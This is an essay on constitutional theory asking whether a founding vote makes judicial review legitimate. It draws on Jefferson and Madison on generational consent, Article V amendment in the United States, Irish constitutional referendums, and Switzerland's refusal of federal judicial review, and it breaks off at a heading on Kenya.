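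In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson asks whether one generation has a right to bind another. His starting principle is that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without using it up or owning it for ever. If a man could burden his land with debts that lasted long after his death, he would be spending his successors' income, and Jefferson thinks the same is true of a whole society.

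To find out when a generation's authority ends, Jefferson first imagines that all its members are born on the same day, come of age together at 21, and die together 34 years later. At 21 they can bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. A society where that many people are born every year and die at the ages in the table always has 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of the adults alive on a given day will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. Since the number of adults stays the same, people who have come of age by then make up the other half. From then on, those who were adults at the time of the decision are a minority of the adults living under it.

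Jefferson applies the result first to debt. He imagines a generation of Frenchmen who borrow from the bankers of Genoa, spend the money on their own pleasures, and promise to pay interest forever, starting after 19 years. He says their children would owe nothing. He concludes by the same reasoning that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right".

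His calculation overstates how long the founders' majority lasts, because it counts everyone who was of age, not just those who agreed. Suppose that every adult in the flag-burning country votes on the court and 60 per cent say yes. With Buffon's death rates, and if both sides die at the same rate, the surviving yes voters will be less than half of the adult population in about six years. Many of the new adults may also like the court, but they haven't voted on it.

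Jefferson's term ran out in 1807, counting from New Hampshire's vote, which completed the required nine states. By the usual count, the Supreme Court had struck down a provision of an act of Congress only once by then, in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). It next did so in 1857, in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, when it held that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories. If Jefferson was right, nearly all the rulings that make judicial review controversial came after the founding vote had lost its authority.

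Jefferson argues that a generation that can repeal a law is not as free as one whose laws expire. The two would be equally free only if a majority could always get its way "fairly and without impediment". In practice, representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to pass various checks. A time limit means that a law's supporters must overcome these obstacles to keep it, rather than its opponents having to overcome them to repeal it.

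Jefferson was not attacking courts, since six months earlier he had told Madison that one advantage of a bill of rights was the "legal check" it would give to judges. His argument also goes much further than a critic of courts needs, because the authority of Congress would expire after 19 years along with that of the judges. But an elected legislature is easier to renew. Voters born after the founding have chosen every member of the present Congress, while the judges' power to overrule Congress still depends on the decision made at the founding.

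### Madison on debts, deadlines and silence

Madison replied in February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but doubted that it suited "the course of human affairs", and he raised separate objections to applying it to constitutions, public debts and ordinary laws.

His objections about constitutions are practical. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each deadline would stir up factions that might not otherwise exist. And if the society failed to act in time, it would have no government.

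Later experience gives these worries some support. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, notes that written constitutions last less than 20 years on average, which is close to Jefferson's term. Many of them have ended in coups or crises. But there are less disruptive ways to consult a new generation. Fourteen American states now ask their voters at fixed intervals, usually every 20 years, whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. If a majority says no, the old constitution continues, as it did in New York after voters rejected a convention by a wide margin in 2017. A vote of this kind avoids Madison's gap between governments, and it gives people who were children at the last vote a chance to decide.

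On debts, Madison points out that the living inherit both the earth in its natural state and the improvements the dead have made to it, and that they owe something in return for the improvements. A country may borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed later generations too. The debt from the American Revolution was of this kind, and 19 years might not be enough to repay it. His condition is that the living should not have to pay more than they have received.

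He used this argument for debts, not for constitutions. A defender of the Supreme Court might extend it and say that Americans have inherited a stable government, so perhaps they owe it to the founders to keep the founders' arrangements. But a debt for an inheritance doesn't require the heir to leave it unchanged. Someone who inherits a house with a mortgage has to pay the mortgage, but she may still move the walls. The benefit would also have to come from strong judicial review in particular, and New Zealanders have inherited a stable government without it.

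Madison has a cleverer objection to letting ordinary laws expire. If they all expired together, property rights would lapse too, and people would fight over whether to restore them. He accepts that obstacles to passing legislation make the power to repeal laws less useful than Jefferson's opponents suppose. But the same obstacles would make it hard to renew good laws. A minority that can now block a repeal could block a renewal instead, which might do more harm.

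Madison saw only one solution, the "received doctrine" that people can agree to established constitutions and laws tacitly, and that we may infer their agreement "where no positive dissent appears". He thought Jefferson needed the doctrine too, because Jefferson assumed that a majority may bind a minority. In Madison's view, that rule comes from an agreement, not from nature, and in strict theory it requires everyone's consent. People reach adulthood every day, and unless their silence counts as consent, the society would have to get each new adult's express agreement or pass all its laws again unanimously.

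The citizen who supported the flag law is a good test of this doctrine. Suppose she writes to her representatives, marches, and votes for candidates who promise an amendment, but the court's ruling stands. By Madison's wording, she has not tacitly agreed to it, because she has dissented openly.

Madison could answer that she has agreed to the rules for making decisions, if not to this decision, because she takes part in elections. But that shows at most that she accepts elections, and if most of her fellow citizens agree with her about flags, she did not lose by majority rule. And if joining in politics counts as accepting all its rules, while staying at home counts as silence, nothing she does could count as refusing. She could emigrate, but the Scottish philosopher David Hume criticised that answer in 1748. He said it was like telling a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep that he accepts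 the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

Tacit consent is more plausible as a claim about the public as a whole. If most people know what the court does and are content with it, officials have a good reason to keep respecting its rulings. But this reason depends on what people think now, so it would be just as good in a country where judges had acquired the power by custom. It therefore adds nothing to the case for a founding vote. It also gets weaker as opposition grows, whether or not the opponents can change anything.

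### Ackerman's rare moments of lawmaking

Later Americans may have done more than silently accept the Constitution. In *We the People* (1991), Ackerman distinguishes two kinds of lawmaking. In ordinary lawmaking, most citizens give politics little attention, and their representatives pass statutes by bargaining. On rare occasions, large numbers of citizens become deeply involved in a fundamental question, argue about it for years, and reach broad agreement. Ackerman thinks only these occasions produce decisions of the people themselves. Courts then protect those decisions from ordinary politicians, who have a much weaker claim to speak for the public.

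As González-Ricoy points out, Ackerman mainly wants to explain American history, and has said he would prefer a constitution that entrenched basic rights as Germany's does. But if he is right about the history, the founding vote was followed by others, and Jefferson's objection is somewhat weaker.

Ackerman finds three great moments of constitutional change, and the existing rules for making such changes were bent or ignored in all of them. The founders needed the consent of all thirteen state legislatures to change the Articles of Confederation, the country's earlier constitution, but settled for approval by conventions in nine states. After the Civil War, Congress shut out representatives from most of the defeated southern states and made approval of the Fourteenth Amendment a condition of their return. During the New Deal, there was no relevant amendment. The Supreme Court struck down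 several of President Franklin Roosevelt's economic programmes in 1935 and 1936. Roosevelt then won 46 of the 48 states, and from 1937 the Court began to uphold similar laws.

Of the two later moments, the one after the Civil War has the better claim to be a new ratification. The Fourteenth Amendment promises every person the equal protection of the laws, and most modern rulings against state laws on individual rights depend on it. Black men, many of them recently freed, helped to elect the southern legislatures that approved it in 1868, though women still could not vote. But the amendment doesn't say that courts should have the last word on equality. Its final section gives Congress the power to enforce it, and the congressmen who wrote it remembered *Dred Scott*, the 1857 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens.

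The voters of 1936 are even harder to count as supporters of judicial review, because they re-elected a president whom the Court was obstructing. One could say they wanted the judges to leave economic policy alone. But a year later Congress refused to let Roosevelt appoint up to six extra justices, even though his party had huge majorities in both chambers. Perhaps, then, the public wanted the Court to change its mind and keep its independence. Either reading is possible, since the public never voted on the question directly.

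Treating a period of political excitement as a referendum raises a serious problem, because someone has to decide afterwards when the people spoke and what they decided. In Ackerman's system, judges do much of this, so they would be ruling on whether the people had renewed the judges' own power. A later volume adds the civil rights movement of the 1960s, when many Americans did support a Court ruling, *Brown v. Board of Education*. But they showed it mostly by getting Congress to pass statutes, and approving of one ruling is different from agreeing that the Court should have the last word on others.

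### Thirteen states that can say no

Americans who dislike a ruling can seek to amend the Constitution under Article V. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states can ask for a convention to propose one, though no such convention has ever been held. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify the proposal, through their legislatures or special conventions.

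An amendment needs the agreement of three-quarters of the 50 states, which means 38, so 13 states can block one by doing nothing. The 13 least populous states had about 14.6 million people in the 2020 census, or 4.4 per cent of the population of the 50 states. Every state except Nebraska has a legislature with two chambers, and both have to approve, so opponents can block an amendment by controlling a single chamber in each of 13 states.

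The smallest states rarely all agree, so it would be unfair to say that 4.4 per cent of Americans usually decide whether the Constitution is amended. The 38 smallest states could also ratify an amendment with only about 40 per cent of the population. Because Article V counts states instead of people, an amendment's success or failure doesn't reliably show what most citizens want.

The flag-burning case has arisen in the United States. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that a state could not punish a man for burning the flag in protest. Congress then passed a national law against flag burning, and in 1990 the same five justices struck it down. Between 1995 and 2005 the House of Representatives approved a constitutional amendment to allow such a law six times, with the required two-thirds majority. In 2006 the Senate voted 66 to 34 for the amendment, one vote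 short of two-thirds.

Nearly two-thirds of the senators had just voted to reverse the ruling, so it is hard to treat a failure to amend as tacit approval. The vote also supports Waldron's complaint that this reply starts from the court's decision.

The flag cases show how much depends on that starting point. If one of the five justices had voted the other way in 1990, the national law would have stood, and its opponents could have repealed it with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. Suppose Congress had been too divided for either side to act. Its inaction would count as the people's endorsement of flag burning after one ruling and of the ban after the other, even though the only difference was one justice's vote.

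Americans have seldom overruled the Court by amendment. Four cases are usually listed. The Eleventh Amendment limited lawsuits against states, the Fourteenth made the former slaves citizens, the Sixteenth allowed a national income tax, and the Twenty-sixth lowered the voting age to 18 in state elections. After the Court struck down two national laws against child labour, Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 that would have allowed it to ban the practice. By 1937, 28 of the 48 states had ratified the amendment, a clear majority but eight fewer than it needed. A later ban survived in 1941 because the Court, by then made up mostly of Roosevelt's appointees, overruled its earlier decision.

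Citizens have some influence over the Court, mainly through the presidents and senators who choose new justices, but it is slow and depends on when justices die or retire. Kis allowed that amendments may be difficult and rare, provided a broad and lasting coalition can pass them. For the child labour laws, such a coalition had to wait more than twenty years after the first ruling, and it won through the appointment of new justices.

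### A people that includes the dead and the unborn

Jefferson, Madison and Waldron all assume that it is the living who must somehow agree. The Italian philosopher Alessandro Ferrara denies this in *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023), which builds on Rawls. He argues that the people who own a constitution include its past and future generations as well as the present one.

In *The Sequential Texture of Democracy*, Ferrara (2024) calls Jefferson's view "serial" sovereignty, because each generation in turn has full power over the constitution. In his own "sequential" view, the generations share that power. Today's voters may amend the constitution, but only in ways that all the generations could accept, and they may not destroy its essential principles. Since those voters cannot be trusted to judge fairly between themselves and the other generations, he wants a trustee, traditionally a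 constitutional court, to represent the whole people across time.

If this is right, a citizen who asks why she should obey a vote held before she was born has misunderstood who voted, because the people did and she is one of its members. Ferrara compares a people to a football team, which wins the match even though only one player scores and others never leave the bench. In the same way, a few hundred representatives can make a constitution for everyone.

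The comparison with a team's substitutes works badly for the American founding. Substitutes share in a victory because they belong to the team and the coach could have sent them on. In 1788 the enslaved people of Virginia were neither members of the political community nor eligible to vote on the Constitution. Their owners treated them as property, and the Constitution helped the owners keep them enslaved.

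Ferrara cannot easily dismiss such facts, because he thinks the true history of a founding matters. He imagines a despot who imposes a just constitution and forges records to show that the citizens wrote it. Later generations believe the story and accept the constitution, but Ferrara says the country would still not be a legitimate constitutional democracy. Michelman (2024), in *Political liberalism, dualist democracy and the call to constituent power*, asks why anyone should care about that history if the country is now fully democratic and morally in order. Postwar Japan, whose occupiers largely imposed its constitution, makes his question hard to avoid. If Michelman's doubt is justified, a good founding vote adds little to a democratic system, which can be sound even if the vote was flawed.

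Ferrara prefers not to rely on tacit consent. He would have the court attribute to the people only commitments that nobody could reasonably reject. This avoids the problem of treating a citizen's silence as consent, but such commitments do not depend on what anybody decided in 1788. And if citizens reasonably disagree about flag burning, any answer the court gives about it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.

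Ferrara thinks a present majority that feels confined by these limits has misunderstood its freedom. A chess player cannot complain that the rules stop her from moving a rook diagonally, because without those rules she would not be playing chess. Citizens who want to share a constitution with their ancestors must similarly keep its defining rules, and if they no longer want to share it, they can make a revolution. This may be a fair reply to a majority that wants to abolish elections, but it is a strange reply to one that wants legislators to have the last word on flags, since New Zealand already works that way and is a constitutional democracy.

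Ferrara says that a legal text has no meaning of its own until someone interprets it. The Italian constitution rejects war, for example, but gives no guidance until judges decide what counts as "war". If so, a court acting as trustee cannot just look up what earlier generations wanted and protect it from the living. The judges, who are living people themselves, have to decide what those generations wanted.

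Gosseries defends the serial view. He thinks people should have power over a decision roughly in proportion to how much it affects them, so the dead, who are no longer affected by today's decisions, should have none. Jefferson's successors may still have good reasons to follow the amendment rules they inherit, because sudden changes are disruptive and people need to plan. But these reasons concern stability, so a majority that ignored the rules might be acting foolishly without wronging the founders.

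Ferrara worries that a country would hardly have a constitution if each generation rebuilt the government. Gosseries agrees that such upheaval would be bad, but for the same practical reasons. He adds that a people could be stuck for centuries with a bad system that its first generation chose.

In *The Transgenerational Demos*, Lever (2025) sees no reason to think that democracy requires judicial review, though she has long defended it as one democratic way for citizens to assert their authority over those who govern them. She also doubts that adding other generations changes the argument, because living people are the first to feel the effects of a court's rulings and generations overlap too much for anyone to separate their claims neatly.

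Lever also questions Ferrara's idea that generations owe one another reciprocity. We may owe our predecessors gratitude, and we owe our successors a habitable world, but these are different obligations. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ordered the legislature to amend its climate law because lax limits on emissions would leave later generations with an unfair burden. Lever thinks the duty to spare them that burden does not depend on what they do for anyone else. The case shows that a court can defend the interests of future generations, which someone might take as support for Ferrara, but a legislature could have set stricter limits itself, and the judges were enforcing a duty that living people already had.

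Ferrara's best reason for choosing a court is that politicians can gain votes by ignoring absent generations. Waldron has argued that judges have an interest too, since they are citizens who will live under their own rulings. According to Ballacci's *Representing the Future* (2025), Ferrara answers that a citizen's general interest in a ruling is much less distorting than a party's interest in power. That seems right but incomplete. Lever points out that judges also feel pressure, because politicians can cut their budgets, add new judges or defy their rulings. Ballacci complains that Ferrara compares courts at their best with legislatures as they are.

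In his reply in the same symposium, *Intergenerational Reciprocity and Sequential Democratic Sovereignty*, Ferrara (2025) presents the book as a defence of the view that a constitution's essential elements cannot be amended, even where the text does not say so. That view limits what voters may change, but it doesn't settle who should enforce the limit. Ferrara had already written in 2024 that the trustee does "not necessarily" have to be a court. He thus concedes a good part of Lever's point, because if another institution could serve as trustee, his theory permits judicial review without requiring it.

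According to Ballacci, Ferrara also wants courts to leave the people enough room to correct judicial interpretations by amendment. The United States probably does not meet this condition. The flag amendment passed the House six times but never reached the states, even though most people would not think it changed the essentials of the Constitution.

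## Ireland and Switzerland: voters who can change the answer

In Ireland, a constitutional amendment can overturn a ruling like the American ones on flag burning if parliament passes it and a bare majority of voters approves it. Irish voters also adopted a constitution that explicitly gave judges the power of judicial review, so the ratification reply is about as strong there as in any real country. Swiss voters faced a similar choice in 1939 and rejected judicial review.

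### The plebiscite of 1937

On 1 July 1937 the Irish voted on a new constitution prepared by the government of Éamon de Valera. According to referendum.ie's *Plebiscite (Draft Constitution) Bill, 1937*, 685,105 people voted for it and 526,945 against, a majority of 56.5 per cent on a turnout of about 76 per cent. One ballot in ten was invalid, but the constitution would have passed even if all the invalid ballots had counted against it. Several women's organisations campaigned against the draft because of its clause on woman's "life within the home". They lost, but women voted on the same terms as men, unlike enslaved women in Virginia in 1788, who had no vote.

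Irish voters could read about judicial review in the draft constitution, whereas Hamilton had to infer it from the nature of a constitution. In the text published by the official Irish Statute Book, Article 15 invalidates any law to the extent that it conflicts with the constitution. Article 34 lets the High Court rule on the validity of any law, forbids parliament to remove such cases from the Supreme Court, and makes the Supreme Court's decisions "final and conclusive".

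But nobody could vote on that power by itself. The ballot asked one question about the whole document, which also created an elected president and laid claim to Northern Ireland. Voters elected a new parliament the same day, and many probably decided on the constitution according to whether they supported de Valera. The result shows that a majority accepted a package in which judicial review was easy to see. That is more than the American conventions showed, but less than a separate vote on the court would have shown.

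The rule for changing the constitution matters more to people living under it now. Article 46 requires an amendment to start as a bill in the Dáil, the lower house, and to go to a referendum once both houses have passed it. The upper house, the Seanad, can only delay the bill. Under Article 47, voters approve the amendment by a majority of the votes cast. Parliament could amend the constitution by itself for the first few years, but since 1941 every change has needed a referendum.

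Irish voters have used this rule to overrule their judges. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that a court may not refuse bail merely to stop an accused person from committing further crimes, and it confirmed this in 1989. In 1996 about 75 per cent of voters approved an amendment that allows judges to refuse bail for this reason when the charge is serious. Turnout was 29 per cent, so little more than a fifth of the electorate voted for the change.

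### Abortion on the ballot

Abortion was already a crime in Ireland when campaigners asked for a constitutional ban. They were worried about judges. In 1973 the Irish Supreme Court had found that married couples had a right to import contraceptives, and the American court had decided *Roe v. Wade* in the same year. The amendment of 1983 was meant to keep Irish judges from following it. It acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn", with "due regard to the equal right to life of the mother". Over the next 35 years voters returned to the subject several times:

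| Date | Proposal | Yes (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1983 | Protect the right to life of the unborn | 66.9 | 33.1 |
| November 1992 | Rule out abortion where the danger to the woman is suicide | 34.6 | 65.4 |
| November 1992 | Protect the freedom to travel abroad | 62.4 | 37.6 |
| November 1992 | Protect the freedom to obtain information about services abroad | 59.9 | 40.1 |
| March 2002 | Rule out the danger of suicide again | 49.6 | 50.4 |
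| May 2018 | Repeal the clause of 1983 and let parliament legislate | 66.4 | 33.6 |

The 1983 clause left much for judges to decide. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that it barred Dublin counselling services from helping women contact British clinics. In February 1992 the attorney general obtained an order to stop a suicidal 14-year-old girl, who was pregnant after a rape, from having an abortion in England. The Supreme Court lifted the order by four votes to one in *Attorney General v. X*. The majority held that abortion was lawful if it was the only way to avoid a real and substantial risk to the woman's life, including a risk of suicide.

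Many people who had voted yes in 1983 thought they had ruled this out, while others thought that an equal right to life required it. The words on the ballot were consistent with both views, so neither the majority nor the dissenting judge could claim to be carrying out a decision the voters had made. Waldron predicted this for abstract rights, and it happened even though the voters were trying to take a question away from judges.

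The government responded with three proposals. On 25 November 1992 the people rejected one and approved the other two, according to the Irish Statute Book. The rejected proposal would have reversed the part of the *X* ruling that dealt with suicide. Liberal voters thought it too harsh, while part of the anti-abortion movement opposed it because it would still have allowed abortion where a woman's life was in physical danger. The ruling survived because people with opposite views voted the same way, so the result is poor evidence that most voters agreed with the judges. A second attempt to reverse that part of the ruling failed in 2002 by about 10,500 votes out of 1.25 million.

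Parliament took until 2013 to pass a law putting the *X* ruling into practice. In 2018, after an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended a change, voters repealed the clause. The constitution now states only that the law may provide for "the regulation of termination of pregnancy", which leaves most of the matter to parliament.

About two-thirds of voters supported adopting the clause in 1983, and a similar share supported removing it in 2018. Nobody under 52 in 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983. It is hard to cast one electorate as the clear-headed Ulysses and the other as Ulysses at the mast, since each had argued about the question for years. Jefferson would have seen the 2018 vote as a new generation deciding for itself, though 16 years later than he thought right.

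### The 1995 bill and natural law

One of the amendments voters approved in 1992 protected the freedom to obtain information about abortion services in other countries, under conditions that parliament could set. Under the conditions the government proposed in a 1995 bill, doctors and counsellors could give a woman the names and addresses of foreign clinics if they also told her about the alternatives and did not promote abortion, but they could not make the appointment for her.

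Some opponents suggested that people had not known what they were voting for in 1992. In the debate recorded in Dáil Éireann's *Regulation of Information (Services outside State for Termination of Pregnancies) Bill, 1995* (1995), one deputy called this "the stupidity theory" and an insult to the people.

President Mary Robinson referred the bill to the Supreme Court before signing it. The lawyers whom the court assigned to argue for the unborn attacked more than the bill. As legalblog.ie's *Referenda Challenges* recounts, the court heard an argument that the amendment of 1992 was itself unconstitutional. This argument relied on natural law, a moral law that is supposed to exist whether or not any legislature or electorate recognises it:

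1. Natural law protects the life of the unborn.
2. Natural law is superior to the constitution.
3. So the people cannot authorise anything that endangers that life, even by amending the constitution.

The second step had some support in the constitution, which describes the family's rights as "antecedent and superior to all positive law", meaning all human-made law. In the contraceptives case of 1973, one judge had also written that natural rights are superior to such law.

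The Supreme Court rejected the argument. According to a law journal article listed in vLex's *Information (Termination of Pregnancies) Bill, 1995*, it held that natural law could not invalidate a constitutional amendment. The court reasoned that the constitution is the fundamental law of the state, that the people adopted it and may change it, and that the judges' task is to interpret it. Earlier judges had found unlisted rights in the constitution, but in the court's view they had never put natural law above it. The court also thought the bill struck a fair balance between the rights of the woman and the unborn. The Oireachtas (1995), Ireland's parliament, then received a message that the bill was "not repugnant to the Constitution" and that the president had signed it on 12 May.

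Irish voters would have had much less control over their court if the argument had succeeded. People disagree about what natural law requires at least as much as they disagree about constitutional rights, so the judges would have had to settle its meaning. Because a referendum cannot amend natural law, the judges could have set aside every vote for the freedom to obtain information.

The court reasoned similarly when opponents of the Maastricht Treaty on European Union asked it to stop a referendum. It refused because a proposal to amend the constitution cannot be unconstitutional if it follows the required procedure. Some constitutional courts have left voters less free to amend their constitutions, so the Irish people's power to overrule their judges depends partly on the judges' decision not to take it away.

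### How far a simple majority answers the objection

Of the 100 citizens in the hall, 70 favoured a law against racist insults, but they could not restore it after the court struck it down because they needed 75 votes. Under the Irish rule they would need 51. The eight of those 70 who had opposed the court from the beginning would have much less to complain about, since their votes would count as much as anyone else's when the community reconsidered the ruling. Charles would hardly count the Irish arrangement as delegation, since a simple majority can take the court's authority back.

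The citizen who supported the flag law is in a better position too. Without strong judicial review, she would need a majority in parliament. In Ireland she would also need to win a referendum. The referendum is an extra hurdle, but every citizen has an equal vote in it and neither side needs more votes than the other. If she loses, her fellow citizens have outvoted her, and they can give her the same answer that legislators give.

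The vote of 1937 does very little to answer the objection. If a foreign army had imposed the same constitution, with the same rule for amending it, citizens today could still vote on equal terms to overrule the court. If the voters of 1937 had instead approved a rule like Article V, citizens today would find it as hard to overrule the court as the Americans who wanted to ban flag burning did, and the 1937 vote would not help them.

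She does face two difficulties. Parliament decides whether to hold a referendum, when to hold it, and what to put on the ballot paper. Between 1983 and 2018 voters answered four questions about abortion, but they were not asked whether to repeal the clause. Someone who wanted repeal in 1992 could vote for travel and information and against the suicide proposal, but then had to wait 26 years for a vote on repeal. Waldron could point out that the politicians who kept her waiting had at least won elections, under a proportional system. But they had a reason to delay, because abortion divided the larger parties and a party can avoid a divisive vote by doing nothing.

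The court's ruling also stays in force if nobody acts. The Dublin counselling services remained under the 1988 ruling until voters changed the constitution, and the 1966 bail ruling stood for three decades. No electorate could vote on every ruling it might dislike. A simple majority can correct the court on large questions that parliament is willing to reopen, but the court's rulings on smaller ones will usually stand.

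Defenders of courts may worry instead that the rule gives minorities too little protection. In 2004, 79 per cent of Irish voters decided that birth in the country should no longer give everyone an automatic right to citizenship. Future children of immigrants had the most at stake, and many of those immigrants had no vote. Kis wanted amendment to be quite difficult for this reason. But Irish voters have not always overruled judges when a government asked them to, since they twice refused to reverse the *X* ruling on suicide.

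### The Swiss vote of 1939

The Swiss constitution's rule is the opposite of Ireland's. Article 190 in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (1999) states that the courts "apply the federal acts and international law". Services du Parlement's *Droit constitutionnel* (2025), a factsheet from the parliament's staff, explains that judges must apply a federal statute even if they consider it unconstitutional. The rule is meant to stop the judiciary from rising above the legislature. Parliament still has a duty to respect the constitution, but no court can enforce that duty by setting a statute aside.

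The rule dates from 1874. Hottelier (2025), in *La légitimité de la justice constitutionnelle*, traces it to the idea that representatives of the people and the cantons (the country's 26 member states) pass federal statutes, and that citizens can demand a referendum on them. A referendum today requires 50,000 signatures within 100 days. A Swiss citizen who thinks a new statute violates rights can therefore ask the other voters to stop it, whereas an Irish citizen would go to court.

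Cantonal laws have no such immunity. The Federal Supreme Court annulled a Geneva rule that allowed religious services on public property only in exceptional cases, although Geneva's voters had approved the law in a referendum. In 1990 it ordered the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden to let women vote in cantonal affairs, which its men had refused to do earlier that year. So the Swiss have long accepted that judges may overrule a local majority, but not that they may use the federal constitution to overrule the national one.

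They had a chance to change this during the economic crisis of the 1930s. In *Angst vor der «Richterregierung»*, Rielle (2010) describes how the federal authorities increasingly declared their measures urgent, which protected those measures from a referendum. Some of them interfered with basic freedoms. In 1936 a committee made up mostly of lawyers submitted 58,690 signatures for a constitutional amendment that would have let the Federal Supreme Court hear complaints that federal legislation violated citizens' rights.

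The committee made an important exception for any statute, decree or treaty that the people had approved in a vote, which the court could not have reviewed. This would have given citizens more direct control over the judges than the Irish have. If they expected the court to strike down a law they liked, they could have collected signatures for a referendum and protected the law from review by approving it with a simple majority, without waiting for parliament. The court would mainly have reviewed urgent measures on which nobody had been allowed to vote.

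The government admitted it was knowingly departing from the constitution, argued that the crisis left it no choice, and warned against a "Richterregierung", a government of judges. Nearly all the parties recommended a no vote. Opponents said that parliament was better than a judge at assessing difficult circumstances, and that the parties would fill the court with their own people once it had political power. Supporters replied that the authorities were using urgency to avoid votes they expected to lose.

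On 22 January 1939, 71.1 per cent of voters and every canton rejected the proposal, on a turnout of 46.6 per cent. Support was highest in Geneva, at 49.9 per cent, and only 11.3 per cent in Fribourg.

Staatsarchiv Aargau's *Eidgenössische Volksabstimmung vom 22. Januar 1939* (1939) records that the Swiss also voted that day on limiting the use of the urgency clause. About 69 per cent approved. Many voters evidently shared the lawyers' complaint about urgent measures but preferred to restrain the government themselves.

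All of these voters were men, because Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. The refusal of 1939 is therefore about as incomplete a decision of the whole people as the American ratification of 1788. In 1999 women and men approved a new constitution that kept the rule, but they voted on the entire text, as the Irish had in 1937.

### Parliament's later refusals

Parliament has repeatedly returned to the question since then (Bühlmann, Hirter and colleagues 2025, *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*). In 1999 and 2003, it refused to let cantons ask the court whether a federal statute invaded their powers. The most serious attempt began with a proposal in 2005. A committee report published by the Swiss Parliament (2011) shows 22 members in favour of repealing Article 190 and two against. Support shrank after the parties and cantons commented, but in December 2011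 the lower house voted 94 to 86 for repeal. The upper house voted 27 to 17 not to consider the bill, and a year later the lower house voted 101 to 68 to drop it. In 2016, a narrower plan to help the cantons lost by 143 to 39.

Two members of the upper house made the latest attempt in 2021. They argued that ten years had passed since the last debate, that events since then had reopened the question, and that review would also protect the cantons. The chamber sent their motions to a committee and asked it to consider emergency powers like those used in the Covid-19 pandemic as well. The committee split six to six, and its chair, who had written one of the motions, broke the tie in their favour. On 12 September 2022 the full chamber rejected both by 29 to 15. During the debate, one member read out a defence of constitutional courts that a colleague had written as a young legal scholar. Another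 member, who had voted on the question ten years earlier, said he had changed his mind and now thought, with the United States in mind, that the country worked better without such a court.

If parliament had agreed to repeal Article 190, the amendment would have gone to the people and the cantons. Its refusals have therefore kept the question off the ballot, much as the Irish parliament did with repeal of the abortion clause until 2018. But 100,000 Swiss citizens can force a vote on an amendment of their own. Supporters of review have not forced another such vote since 1939.

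The Swiss rule is less equal than the Irish one in another respect. An amendment needs a majority of the cantons as well as a majority of the voters, so votes in small cantons count for more. In 2020 a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.7 per cent of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. Combining the Swiss right to force a vote with the Irish rule for counting it would leave less to object to than either country's system does.

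### Review by way of Strasbourg

Swiss judges do review federal statutes against international law, which Article 190 also requires them to apply. In 1974 Switzerland joined the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty enforced by a court in Strasbourg. In 1999 the Federal Supreme Court gave a Convention right priority over a federal statute, in a case about propaganda material of the PKK, a Kurdish militant organisation. According to legalanthology.ch, this created an indirect power of constitutional review, limited to the rights in the Convention and similar treaties. According to *Switzerland and international law*, a page on the official Swiss portal ch.ch, a statute that parliament deliberately passed in conflict with a treaty normally prevails, but human rights guaranteed by international law always come before national law.

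Swiss judges must refuse to apply a statute that violates the freedom of speech in the Convention, but they cannot refuse because it violates much the same freedom in the Swiss constitution. Courts cannot protect economic freedom from statutes in this way, because it is in the constitution but not in the Convention. So for many rights Switzerland has something close to strong judicial review, although its voters rejected the domestic version.

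Parliament approved the Convention without a referendum. The Swiss People's Party, the largest party on the right, raised this in an initiative against "foreign judges". The initiative would have bound the courts only to treaties whose approval had been open to a referendum, which comes close to writing the ratification reply into the constitution. On 25 November 2018, 66 per cent of voters and every canton rejected it. The campaign was also about whether the proposal would endanger Switzerland's trade agreements, and someone who voted no to protect exports had not necessarily formed a view about judges. This weakens the case for calling the vote a late ratification of the Convention.

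### Whether a no vote makes judicial review illegitimate

If a yes vote makes judicial review legitimate in Ireland, a no vote seems to make it illegitimate in Switzerland, and in one sense it does. Judges of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court would be seizing power if they struck down federal statutes under the federal constitution, because the constitution denies them that power and the voters declined to grant it. Charles would reach this verdict however good the judges' decisions were. Popular sovereignty explains why Irish officials should respect their court's rulings and why Swiss judges should respect Article 190.

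That kind of illegitimacy would disappear as soon as the Swiss voted the other way. Waldron makes a different objection, that strong judicial review wrongs citizens, and neither vote is evidence for or against it. If he is right, it is hard to see how the wrong could depend on which side won a vote in the 1930s. The Irish majority would have been entitled to set up the court, but the court would still wrong the people it overruled, though less so because they can overrule it in turn. If he is mistaken, the Swiss rejected an institution that would not have wronged them in this way.

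A vote can show which of two permissible systems a people prefers, but showing that both are permissible takes a separate argument. The Swiss debate of 2022 fits this well. The committee's spokesman presented five arguments on each side, and only one of the ten appealed to what an earlier generation had wanted: that the framers had deliberately kept the judiciary weak. The other nine, about protecting rights, the cantons, politicised judges and who should have the last word, are arguments people would need even if nobody had ever voted.

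Losing the vote had different consequences in the two countries, however. An Irish opponent of the court in 1937 lost some of his say over later questions about rights, and could recover it only if parliament called a referendum. A Swiss supporter of the court in 1939 was outvoted but kept an equal say on all later questions, including any new proposal for a court. On the point that matters to Waldron, then, a majority that refuses judicial review has less to justify to the minority than one that adopts it.

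This may be little comfort to a person whose rights the majority violates. In 2009, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters chose to ban the building of minarets, and many of the Muslims affected were foreign citizens who could not vote. Repealing Article 190 would not by itself have given them a remedy, because the ban is part of the constitution. To strike it down, a Swiss court would have had to claim the power to judge constitutional amendments.

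## Kenya: a court that guards the constitution against its amenders

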